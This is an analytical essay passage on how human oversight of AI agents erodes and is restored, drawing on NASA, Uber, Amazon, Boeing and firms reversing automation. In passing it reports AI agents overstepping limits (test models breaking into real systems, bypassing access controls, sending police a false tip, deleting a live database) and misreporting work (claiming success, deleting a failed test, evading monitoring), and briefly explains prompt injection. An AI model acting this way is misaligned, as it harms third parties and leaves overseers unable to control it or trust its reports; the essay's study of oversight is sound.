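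But ignoring a record without serious harm would also be a mistake. Suppose a firm thinks its agent is equally likely to cause serious harm once in 1,000 batches or once in 10,000. After 500 batches without serious harm, the chance that it has the more dangerous agent falls from 50% to 39%. If serious harm costs $1 million, the expected loss from an unreviewed batch falls from $550 to $450. A review that costs $200 per batch and catches every such error would remain worth paying for until the firm had seen about 2,300 batches without serious harm. If the harm cost only $400,000, the expected loss would fall from $220 to $180, and the firm could justify ending review after the same 500 batches.

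Whether a cut in oversight is an error therefore depends on whether the firm has changed its beliefs about the agent's risk more than the evidence justifies. The evidence also goes out of date, because it applies to one agent doing one kind of work, and a new model or a harder task may carry a different risk.

### Near misses

A firm could learn much more from near misses than from the absence of accidents. Suppose one batch in 100 contains a dangerous error, and one such error in ten causes serious harm. Among firms that each leave 500 batches unreviewed, 61% would see no serious harm, but more than 99% would have at least one dangerous error.

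People often draw the wrong lesson from such errors. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They argue that organisations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures because they count the near misses as successes. In their experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses saw less risk and chose riskier options.

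Hurricanes offer a cleaner test, because a house that escapes one storm by luck is no stronger in the next. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who heard about earlier near misses were less willing to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a particular interest in risk and disasters. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate after being given a probability of damage, which varied. Near misses still made them less cautious. An earlier lucky escape gives people little reason to lower a probability they already have, so their reduced caution looks more like an error than justified learning.

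Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, pointed to a later study by the same three researchers. It found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A firm could apply this finding by describing in its incident reports what an agent's error would have done with worse luck.

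These experiments tested individual choices in imagined situations. A team of engineers with records and colleagues to argue with may judge near misses better, but only if they find them. NASA could inspect the boosters after each flight. A firm that has stopped reviewing its agents' work may never discover the errors that did no damage, so its record can look better because it checks less.

### The argument about AI agents

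The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. He worries that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when they know it isn't. The models do not follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can make them behave worse by hiding instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and vendors and their customers then relax their guard or drop human oversight because, in Rehberger's phrase, "it worked last time".

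A record without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety when deliberate attacks are possible. The calculations above assume that the risk stays constant, but an attacker chooses when to strike and may wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing. A thousand batches without an incident in a year when nobody attacked are little evidence of what will happen in a year when somebody does. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, had been worrying about a related problem, whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm large enough to make headlines.

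Rehberger's essay makes an argument and does not measure how many companies have lowered their standards. Not every move away from human approval fits its argument. Anthropic tested its classifier on planted dangerous commands before relying on it, and compared the result with what people caught. This test is better evidence than a period without accidents, though it covers only the kinds of command tested.

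*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance the evidence supports. A firm that ends review after 500 quiet batches has such a debt in the example with $1 million at stake, but not when $400,000 is at stake. The paper adds that AI systems can weaken the people and procedures that would have caught the errors, so the gap may stay hidden until a case with serious consequences. It is a perspective paper and illustrates the argument with a schematic graph instead of data.

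Changes in norms are harder to measure than changes in behavior. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time, and Wu and colleagues found that most of the careful developers they surveyed let some agent actions through without close review. But a person who skips a check may still think it wrong to do so. To show that the norm had changed, researchers would have to ask developers and managers which actions an agent may take alone, then ask similar people the same question a year or two later. They would also need to know whether the agents had improved, because better agents could justify a more permissive answer.

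### How norms pass between firms

A firm's sense of what is acceptable comes partly from other firms. People who change jobs bring their old employer's habits with them. A vendor's default settings suggest what a normal customer does, and many of the agent programs that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step unless a developer adds one. Trade shows may have a similar effect. A practitioner's account from INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, describes the exhibition floor at Amazon's re:Invent conference. So many vendors were selling products for AI agents that agents felt to the practitioner like the industry's new default, though the vendors had no reason to coordinate their message.

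Stricter norms can spread in the same way. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to INFORMS, "Replit" then became shorthand in product discussions for precautions such as testing agents in isolation first and requiring explicit approval for destructive operations. One firm's failure had given others a reason to ask for human approval. The INFORMS account is one observer's impression, however, and firms may discuss these precautions without adopting them.

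If firms hide their failures, the belief that everyone else skips human review is poor evidence that skipping it is safe. Suppose 100 firms each let 500 batches through unreviewed, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious harm per batch. About 61 firms would have no serious failures. The other 39 or so would have about 50 in total, but may prefer not to discuss them. A manager who asks around would hear mostly from the 61. If all 100 firms pooled their records, 50 failures in 50,000 batches would give a good estimate of the risk.

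Copying a norm also differs from responding to competitive pressure. Firm A may cut review because firm B is taking its customers, or because it sees B operate without review and concludes that review is unnecessary. Both count as competitive decline as defined here, since A would have kept its review if B had. But if B leaves the market, A has a reason to restore review only in the first case, because in the second it still believes review is unnecessary.

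### Whether norms can tighten and stay tight

NASA tightened its standards after Challenger. It began recording every anomaly to track problems over time, let engineers take part in the whole flight review, and gave astronauts a say in the final decision to launch. It also promised to put safety ahead of the schedule. In 2003, 17 years after Challenger, foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth. Foam had been breaking off for years, and NASA had come to accept it much as it had accepted damage to the O-rings.

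Vaughan's *System Effects* examines why the reforms did not prevent this. NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the commission had recommended, and the safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Other improvements took effect but did not last. Vaughan says it is impossible to know how much of this relapse was due to forgetting, the usual explanation, because budget decisions by the White House and Congress also undermined the changes.

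The relapse fits Rasmussen's view that a safety campaign works only while it keeps countering the pressure to save money and effort. This is a single case, though, and Vaughan studied it because it ended in a second disaster, while organisations whose reforms lasted are investigated less often.

Drink-driving in Great Britain is a more encouraging example. Parliament set a legal alcohol limit in 1967, and decades of breath tests and publicity followed. By government estimates, crashes involving a driver over the limit killed about 1,640 people in 1979 and about 200 in 2015. Safer cars and roads account for part of this drop, but drink-driving's share of all road deaths also fell, from about 26% to 12%. By 2022 the estimate had risen to about 300 deaths, or 18% of the total. The improvement has therefore lasted for decades, with police enforcement throughout, but it has not become permanent.

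Aviation has a system for sharing lessons from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976, the US aviation regulator and NASA set up a confidential system, still in use, through which pilots report such events. It addresses both of the problems above by collecting errors that did no harm and passing the lessons on to rival airlines.

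Some aviation norms have also become ordinary practice. Since 1981, US rules have barred airline crews from nonessential conversation during critical phases of flight, which include most flying below 10,000 feet. Pauly's mechanism can help an airline maintain this stricter standard, because most of today's pilots joined their airlines long after the rule took effect and have never known another.

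## Accidents and the restoration of oversight

NASA tightened its standards after Challenger and let them slip again before Columbia. The psychologist James Reason described this pattern in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. He argued that every organisation divides its money and attention between production and protection. Managers can see production every week in output and revenue, but when protection works, nothing happens, so it is easier to cut in quiet periods. After an accident, managers put protection first for a while, but as memories fade they start trading the added safety for output. In one of Reason's examples, mine owners used the miners' safety lamp to work seams that had been too dangerous before, and explosions increased.

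Whether oversight ends up lower after each such cycle depends on what people compare it with when they tighten it.

### The original standard or the last peak

Suppose a firm's oversight starts at 100 and falls by 10% each quarter without an accident. An accident comes every eight quarters, and by the first one, oversight has fallen to 43. The firm then closes half the gap between 43 and the level it regards as normal.

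If the firm always regards 100 as the normal level of oversight, perhaps because a written standard sets it, the first accident raises oversight from 43 to 72. Each later peak is 50 + 0.215P, where P is the previous peak, so the peaks settle near 64. If the firm instead regards its last peak as normal, each peak is 72% of the one before.

| Level the firm regards as normal | Start | After accident 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
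|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original standard | 100 | 72 | 65 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| The last peak | 100 | 72 | 51 | 37 | 26 | 19 |

The two firms respond identically to the first accident. The firm that uses a fixed standard makes a larger correction when its oversight has fallen further, and ten years later its oversight follows a stable cycle. The firm that measures against its last peak makes smaller corrections over time, from 28 points after the first accident to 7 after the fifth, and ten years later it has 19% of its original oversight.

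More thorough corrections don't remove the difference. If the correction after each accident closes 90% of the gap, the firm with the fixed standard returns to about 94 every time, while the other firm is down to 75 after five cycles.

The results also depend on the assumption that accidents happen at fixed intervals. If an accident happened whenever oversight fell to 43, oversight would never fall below that level. The firm that measures against its last peak would have its second accident about five quarters after the first, instead of eight, and its third less than three quarters later. If more reliable agents lengthened the interval between accidents to twelve quarters, oversight would fall further, to 28, before the first accident, although that level may then be enough.

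### Uber's second operator

Human oversight of Uber's self-driving test cars weakened, then tightened after an accident, all within about 15 months. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one at the wheel, ready to take over, and one logging unusual events on a laptop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber merged the two jobs after a new tablet made the logging simpler, and this allowed it to run more test cars.

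On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

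Uber filmed its operators and could have used the video to catch inattention, but managers usually watched it only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in the eleven months to February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and dismissed nine of them. Automotive Fleet reported the board's finding that removing the second operator made this weak supervision worse. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, so a single person was the main safeguard when the driving system misjudged a situation.

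Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, each car again had two people in it. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. This oversight was stricter than before the cut, but the operation was much smaller. Uber tested on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. A second operator in each car costs little when there are few cars. Uber sold the division at the end of 2020, so nobody can know whether it would have kept the second operator if it had returned to large-scale testing.

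### Amazon's senior sign-off

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in one week in March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a six-hour outage that kept millions of customers from checking out or opening their accounts. An internal briefing obtained by the Financial Times linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon then required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported.

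Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer there followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also described the meeting on the outages as part of its regular weekly review, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*, though attendance was reportedly mandatory. If Amazon's account is right, checking AI-written code would have prevented that outage only if the senior engineer knew the wiki was out of date.

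Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the rule added a check rather than restoring one the company had dropped. It is unclear whether the existing reviews had become less careful before March.

The new check also requires enough senior engineers to do it. Wharton notes that the rule came after Amazon had spent years pushing AI to raise efficiency and reduce headcount. Suppose a senior engineer signs off for six colleagues who each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week, at ten minutes per change. That takes 10 hours a week. If cuts among senior staff leave the same engineer responsible for nine colleagues, it takes 15. The engineer will be tempted to spend less time on each change, and the rule doesn't prevent that.

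By June, Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine was arguing publicly against relying on routine human approval. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he says that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one. He attributes this to the normalization of deviance. Amazon's alternative is to limit what each agent may do, log its actions under its own identity, and hold whoever deployed it responsible for the result.

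Brandwine was talking about approving agents' actions, and his remarks don't show that Amazon had withdrawn the sign-off for code. But if he is right about attention, the sign-off could stay in force for years while reviewers checked the code less carefully, and an outsider who read only Amazon's rules would not see the change.

### Anthropic's test environments

Anthropic tests how well its models can break into computer systems before releasing them. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration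 had left them connected. The earliest intrusions happened in April.

Anthropic had relied mainly on the configuration of the test environment to keep the models contained. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only did automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began, and by the end of August it had restarted them with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these safeguards, which include a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

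A second round of tightening followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026) reported that one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that Anthropic did not notice for two months. The company then cut live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). The suspension is to last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents (Europa Press, *Anthropic desconecta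 de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, 2026).

The police tip dates from before most of the August changes, so this sequence does not show that oversight began eroding again within weeks. Anthropic was finding old failures as it searched more widely.

Cutting internet access also differs from restoring human review, because it limits the harm an agent can do and so reduces how much oversight the agent needs. People could hardly have done the checking themselves. A later search covered 481 million transcripts and identified four cases (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). At one minute per transcript, reading them all would take about 4,000 people a year.

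### Boeing's certificates

Aviation has a much longer record. Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft is safe to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can let a manufacturer's staff issue these certificates on its behalf. The FAA withdrew this authority from Boeing in two steps and began to return it in September 2025 (FAA, 2025). It returned the rest in July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

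| Date | Reason for the change | Who issues the certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people | The FAA for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | Poor production quality on the 787 | The FAA for the 787 as well |
| September 2025 | A review of Boeing's production quality | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some aircraft |
| July 2026 | Eight months of similar findings by Boeing and the FAA | Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

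The alternating weeks let the FAA directly compare its own checks with Boeing's on the same production lines, which is better evidence than a period without accidents. But Boeing knew the FAA was making this comparison and had a strong incentive to be strict. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) says that progress on quality and on regaining regulators' trust is crucial to Boeing's ability to raise production.

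Taking over the certificates did not prevent the next serious failure. The FAA had been issuing them for the 737 MAX for about four years when, in January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new jet in flight. Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* notes that the FAA then limited production to 38 jets a month. The fault had arisen during assembly, and the final check missed it. The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, stemmed instead from the design of the flight-control software, which the FAA assesses separately from the condition of each aircraft. A regulator can therefore tighten one check after an accident without addressing the cause of the next one.

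The FAA says returning the certificates will let its inspectors spend more time finding problems earlier in manufacturing. If they do, oversight will fall at the last stage of production and rise at earlier stages. Boeing's wider authority to act for the FAA runs for only three years from June 2025, so the FAA will have to reconsider it in 2028 whether or not there has been another accident.

### How far the cases fit the cycle

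In all four cases, the first response brought oversight to at least its level before the accident. Uber put the second operator back and added a camera, and Amazon introduced a sign-off it had not required before. None of them restored oversight only halfway, as the firms in the numerical example do. But these cases are well known partly because the responses were public, and a firm that changes nothing after an accident is less likely to make the news.

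These cases provide much less evidence about renewed erosion. Only Boeing's has a long enough aftermath, and there the regulator relaxed its control after seven years and a formal comparison, so it is hard to attribute the change to forgetting. Brandwine's argument shows that some people at Amazon doubted routine approval within about three months, though he had spoken about the normalization of deviance since at least 2017. NASA's relapse between its two disasters is still better evidence for a full cycle than anything yet known about AI agents.

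### Who restores oversight

The firm usually acts first. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests within a day of starting its search, and Uber stopped its road tests a week before Arizona's governor suspended its right to test there. But stopping quickly is easier than maintaining stricter oversight for years, and a firm that sets its own level of oversight can also change what it considers normal.

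A regulator can hold a firm to an outside standard if it has the power and uses it. The FAA withheld Boeing's authority for years while production quality remained in doubt. Arizona had much weaker rules, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight of testing among the factors that contributed to the crash. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked the federal road safety regulator to require a safety plan from any company before it tests automated cars on public roads. Uber had voluntarily submitted such a plan in November 2018.

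Insurers had no visible part in these four cases, but they have an advantage over a single firm because they see the losses of many. If one in 1,000 unreviewed batches of agent work causes $1 million in harm, an insurer has to charge about $1,000 per batch to break even. A firm that can review a batch for $200 would then have a reason to do so in every quarter, including quarters without accidents. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm really reviews the work, which is as hard for an insurer as for a rival.

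Courts act late, and sometimes punish someone who cannot restore oversight. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, more than five years after the crash. Punishing her gave Uber no reason to employ a second person in the car. The prospect of paying damages might give it one, but Uber settled quickly with members of the victim's family, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits.

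### Whether rivals respond

OpenAI's accident led Anthropic to begin its review, and Anthropic then urged other developers to do the same. Five days after Anthropic published its findings, OpenAI reported that its own models had broken into a real website during a test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The outside company Irregular had run that test and the tests in which Anthropic found its three incidents. The warning was easy to apply because both developers used Irregular and could look for the same fault.

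Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies slowed or paused some of their work but that neither was stopping. One firm's accident can also affect its rivals by prompting the government to act. The October disclosure led the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

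In other cases, rivals reacted less consistently. After the crash in Tempe, Toyota and Nvidia suspended tests on public roads, while Waymo kept driving and said it was confident its system would have avoided the collision. After Amazon's outages, Google's cloud business described its security work as led by AI with people overseeing it, and did not add an extra sign-off as Amazon had.

A rival's accident should matter most to a firm that uses the same agent. In the earlier example, a serious error would cost the firm $400,000 and review cost $200 a batch. The firm could justify ending review after 500 batches without a serious error. Suppose it then learns that a rival had one serious accident in 500 batches with the same agent. The chance that the agent is the more dangerous kind rises from 39% to 80%. The expected loss from an unreviewed batch rises from $180 to about $330, so review is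 worth paying for again. An accident with a different agent, or one whose cause stays secret, would justify a much smaller change.

An accident can also lead firms stuck at low review to restore it. When restoring review costs 7, firms A and B stay at low review because restoring together is worth 43 to each, while waiting as the other restores is worth 45. Now suppose an accident frightens customers, so that a firm that waits earns 10 instead of 13 in the one round when only its rival has restored review. Waiting is then worth 42, so each firm does better to restore review if it expects the other to. Once both have done so, they can keep it up even after customers forget the accident, because they have already paid the cost of restoring it. A short scare can therefore have a lasting effect on review, as a short price war can. But the scare has to affect both firms' customers, because if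 customers avoid only the firm that had the accident, its rival has no reason to restore review.

### Harm without an accident

This process depends on somebody noticing the harm. In the numerical example, if a firm's oversight falls by 10% a quarter and it never notices an accident, 1.5% of the original level is left after ten years.

Some failures of AI agents cause no outage or crash. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%, for example by merging code without permission. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The software still ran, but if the missing test would have caught a later bug, the firm may fix that bug without ever connecting it to the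 agent or to the review that let the deletion through.

Victims may not notice even a serious intrusion. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had detected anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the April intrusions might have remained unnoticed in the transcripts.

Harm spread thinly over many people is also easy to miss. If an agent wrongly rejects one insurance claim in 200, each affected customer sees a single bad decision, and only someone who compares many claims can tell that the agent is at fault. The errors may even save the firm money. A firm corrects such a fault only if regulators, journalists or its own staff look for it.

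Firms can tighten oversight without waiting for an accident. In spring 2026, months before the intrusions came to light, Anthropic was producing training tasks for its models faster than its staff could vet them. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating. It could do this because automated monitors were already searching for faults that had not yet harmed anyone. But people still had to act on the warnings, and Anthropic later discovered that its reviewers had dismissed some correct ones as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

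## What reversals of automation show

A firm may want people back even when automation has caused no accident, because customers complain or the savings fall short. Such cases test the idea of a ratchet, in which removing people is irreversible. If that idea were right, firms that regretted removing people would be unable to bring them back or unwilling to pay the cost.

If one firm restores human oversight, that shows only that cuts are not always permanent. There can still be a ratchet if restoring oversight is harder than cutting it. It therefore matters how long each reversal took, how many jobs came back, whether the same people filled them, and whether the firm used less AI afterwards.

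### Four well-known cases

Press accounts of firms that regret automation tend to use the same few examples. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) uses Klarna and Ford as examples of an "AI boomerang". Other accounts add Commonwealth Bank of Australia and IBM.

| Company | Time before it changed course | Jobs restored | Same people | Use of AI afterwards |
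|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Just over a year | Two agents at first | No, new recruits | Rose |
| Commonwealth Bank | About three weeks | 45 of 90 | Yes, if they chose to stay | Continued |
| Ford | Not known | About 350 specialists added over three years | Some | Continued |
| IBM | No clear reversal | None confirmed | Not applicable | Continued |

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI assistant in early 2024 and said it did the work of 700 customer service agents. According to CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, the company's need for agents fell from about 3,000 to a little over 2,000. These agents worked for outside suppliers, and Klarna told Gizmodo that the suppliers moved them to other clients.

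In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reported that only two agents were working under the new scheme, and that he still expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to 2,500 within a year. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quoted a spokesperson who called the company "very much still AI-first". About a week later Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the many headlines calling this a reversal were wrong and that Klarna was giving the assistant more work.

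Later figures support the denial. CX Dive (2025) reported that, by Klarna's third-quarter results, the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations, 14% more than a year earlier, while its revenue grew by 27% (Klarna, 2026). That spending covers more than agents' pay, so it can't show how many people came back. But if Klarna were returning to its old staffing, its service costs would probably have grown at more than about half the rate of its revenue.

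**Commonwealth Bank** changed course much faster. In late July 2025, after introducing a bot that sorts incoming calls, it declared 45 customer service jobs redundant, half of the 90 job cuts reported by the Cootamundra Herald. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The staff's union replied that calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal.

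On 21 August the bank apologised and kept the jobs. Its review had taken three weeks, according to Crozier (2025) in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The Finance Sector Union says in *WIN* that managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The 45 people could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. Because the bank had cancelled the cut, it did not need to rebuild a team. It later kept 11 more jobs in other departments, according to the union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*.

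Commonwealth Bank continued to cut staff and extend its use of AI. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes the bank's plans for an agent that connects customers to the right support. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports the union's count of more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank in 2026, though the bank says over 500 of the people affected moved to other roles.

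Ford added about 350 experienced engineers over three years. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought AI and a set of design requirements were enough to produce a high-quality product. Some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*.

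Accounts differ on who the 350 engineers were. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes them as former Ford employees and people from suppliers. Ford later told Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it had added them through "internal promotions or new talent". Nobody has published how many engineers Ford lost because of automation, so the share that returned is unknown. Ford also kept its AI inspection system, which uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants and alerts a worker when it finds a fault.

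In one year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. The veterans may have contributed, but Ford had also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing teams and expanded other checks.

IBM is the weakest case. The Week's *IBM's hiring reset* (2025) says the company automated nearly 8,000 jobs and then sought to hire a similar number of people. But in the same month, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said AI had taken over the work of only several hundred human resources employees (Shibu, 2025, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*). The larger number may come from Krishna's 2023 plan to pause hiring and replace 7,800 jobs with AI, which The Times of India's *3 years after CEO Arvind Krishna said IBM will pause hiring* recalls.

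IBM's total employment rose, but its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal that AI had freed money for other areas, SHRM reported. That is different from rehiring people to do the work IBM had automated. Even so, by August 2025 Information Age was listing IBM among companies that had rehired staff after replacing them with AI.

IBM also plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Fore (2026), in *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*, presents this as a response to the limits of AI, but the company is rewriting the jobs rather than restoring the old ones. Salivio (2026), in *IBM to triple US entry-level hiring amid AI shift*, reports that the new versions include oversight of automated systems.

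### What the surveys count

Four well-known cases can't show how often firms bring people back. The main surveys on this come from Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software; Visier, which sells workforce analytics; Robert Half, which recruits staff; and Gartner, which advises managers. All four companies benefit when employers worry about getting staffing decisions wrong.

Orgvue's best-known finding is that 55% of leaders who made people redundant because of AI admit they made the wrong decision. *The AI Rehire Correction Paradox* (Ellison, 2026), which appears to be machine-written, gives this figure for leaders in general, while Customer Service Manager's *The Truth About Klarna’s Backtrack on AI and the Rehiring of Humans* gives it for executives in the UK. Neither gives the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The wording matters because a manager may regret dismissing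 the wrong people, or too many of them, and still prefer to keep the AI.

Robert Half comes closer to measuring reversals. By Ellison's account, it found that 29% to 32% of companies that had eliminated jobs because of AI had reopened them and hired people again. Orgvue and Robert Half ran separate surveys, but if they had surveyed the same firms, and only firms with regrets had rehired, between 53% and 58% of those with regrets would have brought people back, which would be strong evidence against irreversibility. Also, a company that cut 100 jobs and refilled one may count the same as a company that refilled all 100.

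Ellison also reports that the people hired back often earned 20% to 35% more than the eliminated jobs had paid. Part of that increase pays for new duties, since many of these jobs require skills in handling data and managing change, so not all of it is a cost of restoring human work. Ellison gives no figure for how quickly companies rehired.

Visier used employment records instead of asking managers. It examined 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that 5.3% of people who had been laid off later returned to the same employer, according to TechSpot. That rate had been steady for several years before it began to rise. It covers layoffs for any reason, so most of the returns may have nothing to do with AI. It also excludes jobs refilled with new people, so a company could refill every job and still have a return rate of zero. The distinction matters for human review because a returning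 engineer already knows the company's systems.

Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Among those whose companies had tried AI or autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reported that companies with high returns had cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with low or negative returns. Many firms may therefore cut staff before they know whether the technology works. This fits an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, in which 64% said the fear of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefit. Such hasty cuts should lead to more reversals, as the investment models predict.

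The most widely quoted number is a forecast by Gartner (2026), which predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. The change of title makes the forecast hard to check, because a new "customer adviser" may or may not replace an old "service agent". Robert Half's figure of about 30%, well below Gartner's forecast, is the closest thing to a result so far.

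The forecast also concerns fewer companies than its headline suggests. In a Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced their number of human agents because of AI. If half of those leaders rehire, that would be one in ten customer service departments.

### Which reversals become news

Reversals are easier to see than failures to reverse. Suppose 400 firms regret removing human reviewers. Of these, 100 bring reviewers back and 300 find it too expensive. If the press reports on 20% of the firms that bring reviewers back but only 1% of those that can't, readers will see 20 reversals and 3 failures. It will look as if 87% of regretful firms can restore review, although the true share is 25%.

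Counting the 600 firms that are happy with automation as unable to restore human review would bias the results the other way, making automation look harder to reverse than it is. These firms never try to restore review, so their inaction doesn't show whether they could. Only firms that want human review back provide a fair test, and their managers have reason to hide that they want it.

The Commonwealth Bank case became public because a union contested the bank's figures and took it to a tribunal. *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that Australia's four largest banks have cut or plan to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025, through offshoring as well as AI, compared with the 56 saved in the Commonwealth Bank case. Some of those cuts may be mistakes that no one outside the banks can identify.

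A company may also blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. Gartner's analyst says most recent reductions were partly due to wider economic conditions. If a firm cuts staff in a weak year, calls it automation and hires again when orders recover, it has reversed an ordinary layoff. Counting such cases as reversals of automation would inflate the total without showing how hard automation is to undo.

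### Bringing back workers and bringing back reviewers

A rehired service agent does some of the work that an AI would otherwise do, while a reviewer checks the AI's work and can stop it. Klarna's new agents talk to customers who ask for a person, so those customers don't have to rely on the assistant. But hiring these agents doesn't make anyone responsible for checking the conversations that the assistant finishes alone.

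Klarna could restore that kind of oversight with far fewer people than it once needed to answer customers. Its assistant handles about 1.3 million requests a month. Reading a tenth of them, at two minutes each, would take about 4,300 hours a month, or roughly 30 full-time staff. The number of customer service agents a company employs therefore doesn't show whether it has this oversight.

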